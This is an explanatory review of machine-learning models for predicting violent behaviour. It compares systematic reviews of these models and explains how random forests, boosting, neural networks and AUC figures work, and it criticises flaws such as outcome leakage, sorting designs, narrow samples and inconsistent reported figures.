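# Black-box machine learning for predicting violent behaviour: how accurate the models are and how well they have been tested

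## The models and the reviews that have examined them

A violence prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a person is to commit violence within a set period. Researchers have built such models from the records of prisons, probation services, psychiatric hospitals, police forces and armies, usually hoping to direct supervision, treatment or protection to where it is most needed. Since the early 1990s, a growing number have used machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from past cases instead of following one that a person wrote. Many of these are black-box models, meaning people cannot readily follow how they get from inputs to a prediction. With an interpretable model, a reader can check each step. Examples include a short points score, a small decision tree and a simple regression, which is a formula that adds up weighted facts about a person.

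Several teams have collected and appraised the studies. The broadest review, *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026), covers 38 studies reporting 40 black-box models, with about 2.36 million participants in total. It is called "the Oxford review" here because all four authors work at the University of Oxford. It appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in a journal in July 2026.

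### From a record to a score

Daniel, an invented example, is 27 and about to leave prison. His file shows a first conviction at 16, four previous convictions, one of them for assault, a drinking problem and no job waiting. A model receives this information as a row of numbers: 27, 16, 4, 1, 1, 0. Each number is the value of a predictor, a piece of information that goes into the model. Psychiatrists call predictors that will never change, such as age at first conviction, static risk factors, and those that treatment or circumstances could alter, such as the drinking, dynamic risk factors.

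The model is trained on records like Daniel's for several thousand former prisoners, each marked with whether the person had a violent offence on record within two years. Suppose 20 in 100 of them did, which is the base rate. Given Daniel's record, the model returns 0.31. This is an estimate that 31 in every 100 people with records like his will have a violent offence on record within two years, compared with 20 in the group as a whole. It does not mean that Daniel will be violent. What anyone should do about the estimate depends on a cut-off that people choose. A probation service that flags everyone above 0.25 will treat Daniel as high risk, but would not if it raised the cut-off to 0.35.

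The models use very different inputs. In the Oxford review, the number of predictors ranges from 6, in a Dutch model of violent reconviction, to 446, in a model built from United States Army administrative data. Five of the studies used the text of police reports or medical records, which first has to be converted into numbers. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Methods in Personalized Aggression Risk Prediction* (Tay, Li and Sim, 2022) describes the usual ways of doing this. The crudest is to count how often each word occurs in a patient's notes. Document embedding assigns each document a position in a mathematical space, so that notes with similar content lie near each other. A Korean team instead used images of a projective drawing test. In an American study that Tay and colleagues include, a wristband recorded heart rate and sweat gland activity in 20 young people with autism,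 and the researchers tried to forecast aggression one minute ahead from the previous three minutes of signal.

### From clinical judgement to machine learning

Traditionally, clinicians judged the risk of violence by forming their own opinion. Parmigiani, Barchielli and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of machine learning in predicting risk of violence*, list the objections to this approach: assessors disagree with one another, look for confirmation of what they already suspect, and make ordinary mistakes. Risk assessment instruments, developed in response, are structured checklists or formulas that staff fill in to rate a person's risk. Two of the most common are the HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20) and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. These instruments predict violence better than unaided judgement, but an assessment can take hours, and only a small subset of the risk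 factors remains predictive from one population to another.

Travaini, Pacchioni and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, trace statistical prediction back to the 1920s, citing a 1928 paper on factors for predicting success on parole. The earliest machine learning model in the Oxford review is a neural network from a 1992 doctoral thesis. The model had 17 variables and 106 people with the outcome it was meant to predict.

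Watts, de Azevedo Cardoso and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry*, argue that instruments estimate the risk of groups and do badly on single patients, whereas machine learning might predict at the level of the individual. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because Daniel's 0.31 is also a rate among other people whose records look like his. Machine learning can, however, draw that comparison group more flexibly. For example, a drinking problem might matter a lot for men under 30 with an earlier assault and hardly at all for anyone else. A random forest can pick up such a pattern if the data hold enough cases, while a points score will miss it unless its designer thought to include it.

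### How the main kinds of model reach a prediction

A random forest is built from decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is under 30 or has a previous assault, and each path ends at a point where most of the training cases were violent or most were not. A small tree is easy to read but unstable, since a few different training cases can change its shape. The algorithm therefore builds hundreds of trees, each on a random draw of the training records, and considers only a few randomly chosen predictors at each split, so that the trees make different errors. Daniel's record goes through every tree, and if 155 of 500 end in "violent", his score is 0.31. The forest is a black box because, although anyone can follow Daniel's path through one tree, nobody can keep 500 paths in mind and explain why the total came to 155.

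Gradient boosting also uses trees. Parsaei, Arvin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Learning for prediction of violent behaviors in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* that a random forest averages its trees, while boosting proceeds step by step. It usually starts by giving everyone the base rate. A small tree then corrects some of the errors, another corrects some of what remains, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. The corrections add up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of violence divided by the chance of none. Daniel starts at ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39. If the trees add 0.59, he ends at −0.80, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.80) = 0.31. Each correction can be interpreted on its own, but the sum cannot, because the same predictor can raise Daniel's score in one tree and lower it in another, depending on the rest of his data. XGBoost, which recurs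 in this literature, is a software version of the method.

A neural network multiplies each of Daniel's six numbers by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple curve. It does this many times in parallel with different weights, producing a layer of intermediate values. These feed the next layer, and the last layer gives a single number between 0 and 1. In training, the algorithm repeatedly compares the outputs with the known outcomes and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A network with six predictors and one layer of 20 intermediate values has 161 weights and constants to set, none of which corresponds to anything a probation officer would recognise. This basic form is called a multilayer perceptron. Recurrent networks, a variant that processes a sequence piece by piece, suit written notes.

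A support vector machine treats each person as a point in a space with one axis for every predictor. It finds the boundary between violent and non-violent cases that leaves the widest margin, allowing some cases on the wrong side at a penalty. If the boundary is straight, each predictor has one weight and the model is fairly readable. Researchers often want a curved boundary, which they get with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two people's records are. Daniel's result then depends on his similarity to a set of training cases that lie near or beyond the margin (the support vectors), and drinking no longer has a weight of its own. The raw result is the side of the boundary he falls on and his distance from it, and a further step converts this into a probability such as 0.31.

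A super learner is a weighted blend of other models. The researcher fits several candidate models, uses each to predict outcomes for people left out of its fitting, and then finds the weights that make the blended prediction most accurate. If a regression gives Daniel 0.24, a random forest 0.31 and a boosting model 0.36, and their weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the blend gives him 0.31. Explaining that figure would require explaining the forest, the boosting model and the weights.

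Random forests are the most common type in the Oxford review, with 12 of the 40 models, followed by gradient boosting and neural networks with 9 each and super learners with 3. These are counts of models, although Kozhevnikova and colleagues label them as counts of studies. The percentages beside them are shares of the 40 models, and the nine gradient boosting models come from seven studies, two of which contributed two models each. The other seven models in their list of studies are five support vector machines, one model built on BERT (a Google language model that is itself a neural network), and one that they classify as k-nearest neighbours.

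That last label is wrong. The model, from a 2023 study of prospective mass shooters, used k-means, not k-nearest neighbours. K-nearest neighbours is supervised, meaning it uses cases with known outcomes. To score Daniel, it would find, say, the 20 former prisoners most like him and report how many became violent. K-means is unsupervised. It sorts people into a chosen number of clusters by similarity without using outcomes, so the researcher must then establish whether a cluster has anything to do with violence. Watts and colleagues excluded clustering from their own review for this reason.

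Defining "black box" by method is also somewhat rough. Kozhevnikova and colleagues class decision trees as interpretable, which is true of a tree with four splits, but one tree in the review by Watts and colleagues had 123 nodes, and most people would find it hard to follow.

### Building a model and testing it

Development means choosing predictors and fitting the model to training data. Internal validation tests the model on data from the same source as the training data. External validation tests the finished model on people from another place or period.

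The usual form of internal validation is k-fold cross-validation. With 1,000 records and k set at 5, the researcher splits the records at random into five slices of 200, fits the model on four, tests it on the fifth, repeats this until each slice has served once as the test, and averages the five results. The reviews do not all define "validation" the same way. The Oxford review counts cross-validation as internal validation, so all 38 of its studies have some. Parsaei and colleagues classed cross-validation scores as training performance and used "validation" only for tests on data held back entirely or taken from another group of patients. A study can therefore count as validated in one review and not in another, even if both agree on what its researchers did.

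### What each review covers

Kozhevnikova and colleagues searched nine bibliographic databases and Google Scholar in July 2024 and again in September 2025, with no limit on language or date. They included any study that developed or validated a black-box model to predict violence, in any population, using the World Health Organization's definition of violence, which includes threats. They excluded studies of reoffending that did not treat violence as a separate outcome, studies that predicted who would become a victim, and studies that used only biological data such as brain scans or genes. The protocol, *Machine learning for predicting violent behaviour*, also excludes "white box and non-machine learning models", according to the published review because other authors had already covered the regression-based tools. Where a study compared several black-box models, they kept only the best-performing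 one. This kept the list manageable, but it also means that the 40 models are a favourable selection from all those tested in the studies.

The other reviews are narrower. Parmigiani and colleagues covered psychiatric patients in general and forensic settings (forensic services treat patients who have come through the courts). Tay and colleagues looked only at aggression on inpatient psychiatric wards. Watts and colleagues also limited their review to people with psychiatric disorders but included rearrest and reconviction as well as violence, and Parsaei and colleagues covered schizophrenia and related disorders. Travaini and colleagues covered all kinds of reoffending, so only some of the studies they reviewed concern violence. *Predicting Violent Extremism with Machine Learning* (Richardson, 2023) is a scoping review, which maps existing research without necessarily assessing its quality.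 It kept 18 of 53 articles. Half of the 18 used support vector machines, and the number of predictors ranged from 17 to 7,556.

| Review | Last search | Population | Studies | Models admitted | Results pooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozhevnikova and colleagues (the Oxford review) | September 2025 | Any | 38 | Black-box only | No |
| Parsaei and colleagues | September 2023 | Patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders | 18 | Machine learning; regression if the study evaluated the model | No; models ranked within studies and ranks averaged |
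| Richardson | July 2022 | Violent extremism, worldwide | 18 | Machine learning | No |
| Watts and colleagues | April 2022 | Psychiatric patients | 20 | Supervised learning, including regression | Yes, 9 studies |
| Tay and colleagues | April 2022 | Psychiatric inpatients | 8 | Artificial intelligence methods, including regression | No |
| Parmigiani and colleagues | February 2022 | Psychiatric patients, general and forensic | 8 | Machine learning, including regression | No |
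| Travaini and colleagues | January 2022 | Offenders | 12 | Machine learning, including regression | No; scores simply averaged |

The summary figures from the reviews by Watts, Parsaei and Travaini and their colleagues do not describe black-box models alone, because all three reviews include logistic regression. Supervised learning covers any method that fits a rule to known outcomes, and logistic regression qualifies because it fits a weighted sum of predictors and turns it into a probability. Watts and colleagues therefore included a six-variable logistic regression on 94 patients in a maximum-security unit alongside random forests. Of the nine studies they pooled, three rest on models that the Oxford team would call interpretable: that regression, a Naive Bayes classifier (a simple method that combines the evidence from each predictor separately), and a study that fitted logistic regressions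 and single decision trees. Parsaei and colleagues excluded regression studies only when the researchers had neither evaluated nor validated the model, and two of their 18 studies used logistic regression alone. In the review by Travaini and colleagues, logistic regression was most often the best-performing method. The Oxford review does describe black-box models, but because it leaves out regression, its list of 40 cannot show whether the extra complexity improved the predictions.

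### How far the reviews share their evidence

The reviews overlap less than one might expect. Six of the 20 studies in the review by Watts and colleagues also appear in the Oxford review, as do four of Parsaei's 18, three of Parmigiani's eight, three of Tay's eight and two of Travaini's 12. Some of these are the same study, so only ten different studies are shared, and the other 28 on the Oxford list appear in none of those five reviews. The six reviews, not counting Richardson's review of extremism, list 77 separate studies in 104 entries. Differences in population explain much of the low overlap, as does the Oxford review's rule on separate violence outcomes, which excludes most studies of general reoffending.

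They do not explain all of it. Two sizeable hospital studies appear in the reviews by Parmigiani, Watts and Tay but are missing from the Oxford list. One is a 2018 analysis of 29,841 records from a psychiatric centre in Texas. The other, published in 2019, used support vector machines on clinical notes from two Dutch sites and tested each site's model at the other. This is external validation, which is rare in this field. The Dutch study appears to meet the Oxford rules. The Oxford search may have missed the Texan study because the search terms cover violence, crime and reoffending but not aggression or assault, and the Texan researchers wrote of "aggressive events". Screening is another possible explanation. Under the protocol, at least two people were to screen each study independently, but one reviewer went through all the titles and abstracts and a second checked a random fifth. The Oxford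 list is still the best starting point for finding these models, but it is incomplete.

Where the reviews overlap, they sometimes rely on the same patients. A Canadian study of 275 people with schizophrenia, published in 2020, appears in five of the six lists, so a reader who treats those five reviews as separate confirmations counts its patients five times. Repetition also occurs within a single review. Eight of the 18 studies in Parsaei and colleagues use the same Swiss project's set of offender patients. Papers with different titles can also draw on the same project. The Oxford review includes a 2018 re-analysis of the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, an American project that followed psychiatric patients after discharge, and Watts and colleagues list two earlier papers from it.

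## Establishing what was predicted, in whom and where

Kozhevnikova and colleagues chose their studies using the World Health Organization's definition of violence, which covers psychological harm and deprivation as well as threats and injuries. Almost anything a researcher might call violence fits this definition, including a soldier's serious assault, a man's second attack on his partner and a patient's threat to a nurse. A model's good score for predicting one of these is little evidence that it can predict the others.

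### Seven kinds of outcome

The Oxford review divides its 38 studies into seven groups by outcome. Five concern crime, and two concern violence that may never reach a court. In the table, a case is a participant who had the outcome. The first column of cases gives the figures from the review's summary. The second adds up the cases the review lists for each study, and shows in brackets how many studies gave a figure.

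| Outcome | Studies | Cases (summary) | Cases (study list) | Participants | Mean follow-up | Male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General criminal violence | 6 | 6,424 | 7,093 (5) | 979,428 | 5.0 years | 90.5% |
| General violent recidivism | 12 | 2,679 | 17,570 (9) | 583,102 | 3.8 years | 88.9% |
| Intimate partner violence | 5 | 398 | 398 (2) | 496,248 | Not reported | 69.7% |
| Repeat intimate partner violence | 2 | 1,492 | 1,327 (2) | 71,861 | 3.0 years | 100% |
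| Extremism | 2 | 1,420 | 1,420 (2) | 2,328 | Not reported | Not reported |
| General violent behaviour, not necessarily criminal | 4 | 5,251 | 3,134 (4) | 34,460 | 2.4 years | 88.5% |
| Inpatient violence | 8 | 2,314 | 2,816 (7) | 255,766 | 0.9 years | 67.4% |

Recidivism means a new offence by someone who has offended before. One American study predicted both violent recidivism in general and repeat violence against a partner, so it appears in two rows. That is why the rows add up to 39 studies, and it may also be why their participants add up to more than the review's total of 2,362,029. For repeat partner violence, the review gives both 2.8 years and 156 weeks, but 156 weeks is 3.0 years.

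The two columns of cases should agree, but they differ in five rows. The widest gap is in violent recidivism, where the summary has 2,679 cases although one study in the group alone had 6,455. For general violent behaviour, the summary figure of 5,251 is exactly the total obtained by counting a Colombian study's 2,117 cases twice. The summary is therefore unsuitable for calculating base rates. It would imply that fewer than one person in 200 committed a new violent offence in nearly four years, whereas the study list gives at least three in 100, with three studies still missing from the count. The row for intimate partner violence is also misleading, because its 398 cases come from only two of the five studies.

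The longer researchers follow people, the more cases they record. In one American study on the list, 1,755 people had a new violent offence within six months and 8,526 within two years, nearly five times as many. Daniel's 0.31 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing that it covers two years. Average follow-up times can also hide short ones. According to the review by Watts and colleagues, one Dutch model in the inpatient group covered only the first 30 days of an admission.

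The five-year average for general criminal violence cannot describe all six studies in the group, because at least two of them had no follow-up and sorted people by an offence already on file.

### Forecasting an act and sorting by a past one

A forecasting study records what is known about people at a starting date and then finds out who later became violent. It can use old records, provided the researchers take predictors only from before that date. A sorting study starts with people whose acts are already known and tests whether a model can identify the kind of act from other information about them. Statisticians call this second task classification, but many authors use "prediction" for both, and Kozhevnikova and colleagues complain of the confusion.

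In *Predicting offenses among individuals with psychiatric disorders* (2021), Watts, Moulden and colleagues studied 1,240 patients from ten forensic psychiatric facilities in Ontario, Canada. All had faced a criminal charge, and the courts had found them either unfit to stand trial or not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The charge was violent for 863 patients, non-violent for 253 and sexual for 124. The team trained random forests, support vector machines and elastic net (a form of logistic regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors) to tell these groups apart. The best model for separating sexual from violent offences used 20 variables and correctly classified 83.26% of one group (sensitivity) and 77.42% of the other (specificity).

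None of the models could tell violent from non-violent offenders, even when the team fitted separate models for men and women, according to an earlier version of the paper included in Watts's (2020) master's thesis, *Risk Prediction in Forensic Psychiatry*. Watts suggests that the two groups may have similar clinical profiles. The abstract of the published paper does not mention this result.

The two versions also draw different conclusions from largely the same figures. In the thesis, the models have accuracy "comparable to" that of existing risk assessment tools, which have AUCs of 0.70 to 0.80, while in the journal version they "can show greater accuracy". Neither comparison is valid, because the existing tools estimate whether a person will offend, and all 1,240 patients in this sample had offended.

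Kirchebner, Sonnweber and colleagues (2022), in *Stress, Schizophrenia, and Violence*, did something similar with 370 patients with schizophrenia and related disorders in a forensic clinic in Zurich, to find out whether the number and type of stressful experiences in a patient's life were associated with a more serious offence. According to Parsaei and colleagues, 294 patients had committed a violent offence and 75 a non-violent one, and the best model, a set of boosted trees, reached an AUC of 0.83. The research question was about causes, and the design is a reasonable way to generate ideas about them. The problem is that the reviews by Parsaei and colleagues and by Watts and colleagues both list the 0.83 in a table of predictions.

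The Zurich model had to separate violent offenders from other offenders. A clinic that wants to prevent violence has to separate future violent offenders from everyone else, most of whom will never commit any offence. Because the comparison groups differ, a high score on the first task is little evidence that a model can do the second.

Changing the comparison group can reverse the direction of a predictor. In the Zurich data, 68% of the violent offenders had been socially isolated as adults, against 84.9% of the non-violent ones, so isolated offenders were less likely to be violent. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who have not yet offended, 60 later commit a violent offence, 15 commit a non-violent one (roughly the Zurich ratio) and 925 do neither. The offenders are assumed to have the Zurich rates of isolation, and 40% of the other 925 are assumed to be isolated. Among the offenders,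 isolated patients are less likely to be violent (41 of 54, or 76%) than the rest (19 of 21, or 90%). Among all 1,000 patients, isolated patients are about three times as likely to become violent as the rest (41 of 424, or 9.7%, against 19 of 576, or 3.3%). The 40% is invented, but the Zurich study cannot be used to check it because it included only offenders.

Adding non-offenders helps only partly. *Offenders and non-offenders with schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Kirchebner, Lau and Machetanz, 2023) compared 370 offender patients with 370 who had not offended. This is closer to the comparison a clinic needs, but the researchers fixed the share of offenders at half, far higher than in an ordinary psychiatric service. The offences had also already happened.

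At least four of the 38 studies in the Oxford review are sorting studies: the one from Ontario, one by Sonnweber and colleagues from the Zurich clinic, a Canadian one that identified violent patients from their past records, and the study of mass shooters discussed below. Four of the nine studies that Watts and colleagues pooled are also sorting studies, which makes their average harder to interpret.

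### What the records capture

Hardly any study observes violence directly. Researchers rely on records made for other purposes, and each type of record has its own errors.

Arrest records are available early and cover many incidents that never reach a court, but they miss unreported assaults and include people who did nothing. They also depend on where police look. Suppose that 20 in 100 released prisoners commit a violent offence in each of two districts, but police arrest 12 of them in one district and 6 in the other. A model that uses the district, or anything correlated with it, as a predictor will rate people in the first district as twice as risky. Testing the model against the same arrest records will not expose the error.

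Convictions are stronger evidence that the act took place, but they miss more violence because witnesses withdraw and prosecutors accept pleas to lesser charges. Courts are also slow. If Daniel commits an assault in month 20 and a court convicts him in month 28, a study that counts convictions within two years will record him as non-violent. In psychiatric samples, conviction records can miss every case. A finding of not criminally responsible is not a conviction, and a person unfit to stand trial does not get a verdict, so conviction records would not have included the charges against any of the 1,240 Ontario patients.

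Legal categories also create differences between studies. The Zurich team followed Swiss law, which classed arson and robbery as violent offences but threats as non-violent. The WHO definition includes threats, so a patient who threatened a neighbour with a knife could be a case in one study and a comparison subject in another. The Zurich team also counted rape as violent, whereas the Ontario team kept sexual offences separate.

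Incident reports from hospital wards include shoves and threats that would not lead to an arrest, so they record far more violence than arrest records do. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Application of machine learning in predicting aggressive behaviors from hospitalized patients*, define aggression as hostile verbal or physical behaviour, including the destruction of objects. They cite a meta-analysis in which between 15.3% and 53.2% of patients with schizophrenia in Chinese hospitals had been aggressive during their stay. Differences in how hospitals counted aggression probably explain part of that range. In their own study, they classed 611 of 2,037 patients as aggressive because they scored at least 4 on the Modified Overt Aggression Scale, which gives points for verbal abuse and damage as well as for assaults. Another Chinese team in the review by Parsaei and colleagues used a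 threshold of 5 on the same scale.

Ward reports are also written by staff who know the patients, and who may record a shove by a man they consider dangerous but overlook the same shove by someone else. If worried staff prevent an assault by giving a patient extra medication or assigning a second nurse, he goes into the data as non-violent, and the model learns to treat his warning signs as harmless.

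Clinicians' ratings are the outcome furthest from actual violence. An Australian study in the inpatient group used text from electronic records to predict forensic risk ratings, which, as Watts and colleagues note, stood in for violence to others. Its accuracy of 69–77% is how often the model agreed with the clinicians. Even with 100% accuracy, it would have reproduced their mistakes, and it would still be unknown whether the patients became violent. Such a model might save staff time, but it cannot improve on the clinicians' assessments.

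### When the outcome gets into the predictors

Kozhevnikova and colleagues found two faults in how the 38 studies defined and determined the outcome. In six studies (15.8%), predictors may have formed part of the outcome's definition. In five (13.2%), it was unclear whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors.

The first fault makes prediction partly circular. Suppose a study predicts aggression in the first month of a ward stay using, among other things, a hostility score that nurses fill in during that month. A patient who hits someone in week two will get a high score because of it, and the model will then use that score to "predict" the blow. The same can happen less visibly with diagnoses. In the Ontario study, the strongest predictors included earlier charges for indecent acts and a diagnosis of paraphilia, a disorder of sexual interest. Of the 124 sexual offenders,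 34 had this diagnosis, compared with only 19 of the 863 violent offenders. Doctors may reach such a diagnosis partly because of what the patient has done. Watts, Moulden and colleagues acknowledge that many of their patients had been in the criminal justice system before anyone diagnosed them, and that predictors may therefore derive from earlier offences.

The second fault is that the person coding the outcomes has already seen the predictors. A researcher reading a case file finds the note "altercation with another patient, no injuries" and has to code it as violent or not. If the researcher has just read that the patient has three previous convictions for assault, they are more likely to code the note as violent. Previous convictions will then look more predictive than they are. This is easy to avoid if one person extracts the predictors and another, who has not seen them, codes the outcomes.

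Timing can cause a related error even when definitions are clear. Another Zurich study, in the review by Parsaei and colleagues, separated patients who had killed someone from those who had committed other offences. Its leading predictors included the length of the current forensic hospitalisation and the dose of antipsychotic medication at discharge. Both come after the offence, and the length of stay is partly a consequence of it, since people who kill are usually detained for longer. The study by Sonnweber and colleagues also used length of stay. A clinician judging a patient's risk before an offence has neither figure. Readers can quickly check for this error by asking whether each listed predictor could have been known on the day of the forecast.

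### A sample of mass shooters and nobody else

Ahmed and Okoroafor (2023), in *An ML-Powered Risk Assessment System for Predicting Prospective Mass Shooting*, built a web tool meant to help police and social services identify future mass shooters. Their data covered 180 mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2022. They narrowed 106 facts about each shooter and shooting down to 28. The Oxford review lists an accuracy of 0.91, which looks like one of the better scores in the review.

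All 180 people in the data were mass shooters. The k-means model divides them into four clusters, and the tool reports how closely a new person resembles earlier shooters. Ahmed and Okoroafor trained the model on 126 records and tested it on 55, which adds up to 181 rather than 180. They give a percentage for each test record, such as 71, 88 or 100, and the average is 91.24%. A yes-or-no prediction about one person is either right or wrong, so a figure of 71% for a single record cannot be accuracy in the ordinary sense. It appears to measure how similar the record is to those of earlier shooters.

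The paper gives the usual formula for accuracy, which counts correct predictions about both people who committed a shooting and people who did not, but its data include only people who did. A tool that labelled every resident of the United States a future mass shooter would therefore get a perfect score on this test. If a country has 250 million adults, 600 of whom will commit a mass shooting in the next year, a tool that catches all 600 but wrongly flags just 1% of the rest will flag about 2.5 million people, of whom about one in 4,200 is a real case. The false alarm rate is the most important fact about the tool, and the study could not estimate whether it is 1% or 60%.

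The choice of predictors adds to the problem. The 28 predictors include the state, region and type of area where the crime took place, and the criminal sentence, which does not exist until after the crime. The coding of categories is also odd. For previous serious crimes, the paper lists "no evidence", homicide, rape, robbery and other categories, ending with arson, with weights from 0 to 8. If the weights follow the order of the list, homicide gets 1 and arson 8, so on this predictor a past arsonist is eight times as far from a person with a clean record as a past murderer is. Because the method works by distance, this arbitrary coding affects which people it treats as similar.

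Ahmed and Okoroafor also state no rule for including a shooting in the sample. They report more than 600 mass shootings in 2022 alone, so the sample's 180 cases over 57 years must reflect either a much narrower definition or a selection of cases.

Profiles of shooters tend to lead to the same mistake. *Machine Learning and the Prevention of Mass Shooting in the United States* (2023), a project summary published by the US Department of Justice, reports that most of the people studied had experienced certain traumatic events and mental illnesses. That would help with prediction only if these were clearly rarer among comparable people who never shot anyone. A useful study would include such people, for example by taking everyone reported to a police force over several years for making threats and then establishing the outcome for all of them.

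The other extremism study has a comparison group, but an unusual one. Without the 180 shooters, 1,240 of the remaining 2,148 people (58%) are cases. No group that a police force would realistically screen contains such a high proportion of people who go on to commit violence.

### The people in the samples

Men made up 87.7% of the participants in the Oxford review, and some individual datasets had an even smaller share of women. The Zurich clinic's data, for example, included 339 men and 30 women. A model trained on 30 women has learned almost nothing specific to women, so its score for a female patient is largely an extrapolation from men. The share of women was highest in the inpatient violence and intimate partner violence groups, at roughly a third each. In the five groups that reported age, the average was between 31 and 39, so teenagers and older people contribute little data.

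A large total can also hide how specific the population is. The United States Army model accounts for 5,771 of the 7,093 listed cases of general criminal violence. Soldiers have passed a selection process, they have jobs, and their employer keeps unusually full records on them, but very little of this is true of people leaving prison.

The geography is narrow as well. Counting the countries that Kozhevnikova and colleagues list for each study gives the following distribution.

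| Region | Studies | Share | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | 45% | |
| Europe | 10 | 26% | United Kingdom and Netherlands (2 each), Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Asia | 4 | 11% | Bangladesh, China, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Canada | 3 | 8% | |
| Australia | 2 | 5% | |
| Latin America | 2 | 5% | Brazil, Colombia |
| Africa | 0 | 0% | |

Of the 38 studies, 34 (89%) come from high-income economies, according to the World Bank's income groups at the time of publication. Three come from upper-middle-income countries (Brazil, China and Colombia), one from a lower-middle-income country (Bangladesh) and none from a low-income country. None of these four concerns reoffending after prison, the largest group in the review. The Brazilian study may not be about forecasting people's behaviour, since its title describes a "criminal macrocause classification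 model", which suggests sorting crimes by cause. The origin of extremism data is often vague. In *Predicting Violent Extremism with Machine Learning*, 11 of the 18 studies did not focus on any particular region.

Interpersonal violence is among the leading causes of death and serious injury in many low- and lower-middle-income countries, as Kozhevnikova and colleagues point out, but their review contains only one study from these countries. That study modelled domestic violence in Bangladesh using nine predictors, and the number of cases is not reported. The review excluded regression models, so simpler tools may well have been tried in such countries. But a health ministry or prison service in Kenya, for example, has no local results for black-box models.

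Importing a model would not fill the gap. Models often lose accuracy in a new setting, and there are reasons to expect larger losses here. A model trained in a country where 20 in 100 released prisoners commit a new violent offence within two years will, on average, underestimate the risk by about half in a country where 40 in 100 do, unless its predictors happen to account for the difference. Predictors may also change in meaning. "No previous convictions" is informative where police and courts deal with most serious assaults, but much less so where few victims go to the police. Missing reports would hamper a local study too, because they would distort the outcome against which researchers test the model. Researchers there might have to collect outcomes themselves, for example by interviewing former prisoners and their families, before they could train a model.

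## Reading the accuracy figures

The main performance figure for 29 of the 40 models in the Oxford review is the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. Anyone acting on a score also needs other information, such as how many of the people a model flags will become violent and whether a forecast of 31% means that about 31 in 100 people will. Far fewer studies report these figures.

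### What an AUC counts

Suppose Daniel is one of seven released prisoners. After two years, three of them have committed a violent offence and four have not. The model had given them these scores:

| Outcome | Scores |
|---|---|
| Violent | 0.60, 0.31 (Daniel), 0.15 |
| Not violent | 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 |

The AUC is the share of pairs of one violent and one non-violent person in which the violent person has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The violent person with 0.60 scored higher than all four non-violent people, and Daniel, with 0.31, scored higher than three. The violent person with 0.15 scored higher than one, who had 0.05, and tied with another, which adds 1.5. The total is 8.5 out of 12, so the AUC is 0.71.

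The name "area under the curve" comes from a graph that plots the share of violent people flagged against the share of non-violent people flagged, at each cut-off from 1 down to 0. The area under this curve is also 0.71.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all seven would leave it at 0.71, even though Daniel's forecast would drop from 31% to 15.5%. It also does not depend on how common violence is, so adding another thousand non-violent people with the same spread of scores would not change it.

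An AUC can fall below 0.50, which means the model ranks people worse than chance, although Kozhevnikova and colleagues give the range as 0.50 to 1. Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2013), in *Which method predicts recidivism best?*, compared 11 statistical and machine learning methods on Dutch conviction records. One method, a flexible form of regression, had an AUC of 0.379 for new sexual offences among the people kept back for testing. That test group contained only about 17 reoffenders, so a few unlucky scores could have a large effect on the AUC.

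A model's AUC can also be a few hundredths higher just because it was tested on a more varied group of people. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Washington's Offender Accountability Act* (2007) describes a test of a regression-based points score on 51,648 offenders released or placed under supervision. For violent felonies, the AUC was 0.701 among men and 0.722 among women, but 0.732 for everyone together. The combined figure is higher because it also counts pairs of a man and a woman, which are easier to rank since 11.0% of the men and only 3.0% of the women committed a new violent felony.

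Verbal labels for AUCs don't help in comparing studies, because researchers apply them differently. Tollenaar and van der Heijden cite one scale on which 0.70 is "acceptable" and 0.80 "excellent", and other researchers who call anything above 0.75 "large". The Washington report describes the 0.70s as "moderate". Kozhevnikova and colleagues decided against such thresholds, partly because researchers often choose them after seeing the results, but they still conclude that the published models generally showed "good discrimination performance" (discrimination is what the AUC measures).

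### The spread of AUCs in the Oxford review

Of the 29 AUCs in the review's main table, five are below 0.70, 16 are between 0.70 and 0.80, three are between 0.80 and 0.90, and five are above 0.90. The median is 0.76, so when the typical model scores one violent and one non-violent person, it gives the non-violent person the higher score about one time in four.

The review's abstract gives an AUC range of 0.50 to 0.98, and the preprint's abstract gives 0.68 to 0.99. Neither matches this table, which runs from 0.63, for a Canadian random forest predicting violence in people with schizophrenia, to 0.99, for the Brazilian model that appears to sort crimes by cause. The table is the best guide because it ties each figure to a named study. The review also states that 29 of the 38 studies (76%) reported an AUC, but two studies contributed two AUCs each, so the correct count is 27 (71%).

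The spread differs by outcome:

| Outcome | AUCs | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General criminal violence | 3 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| General violent recidivism | 11 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Partner violence, first or repeat | 4 | 0.65 | 0.685 | 0.71 |
| Extremism | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| General violent behaviour | 3 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Inpatient violence | 7 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
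| All | 29 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The AUCs for violent recidivism are the most consistent. Ten of the 11 lie between 0.71 and 0.78, although the researchers worked in six countries and used methods including neural networks and support vector machines. The exception, 0.85, is for a forecast of only six months, and the same American team's two-year model has an AUC of 0.78. Partner violence looks harder to predict, with no AUC above 0.71. Among groups with more than three models, AUCs vary most for inpatient violence. Small samples and design faults can inflate an AUC, so the five figures above 0.90 need particularly careful checking.

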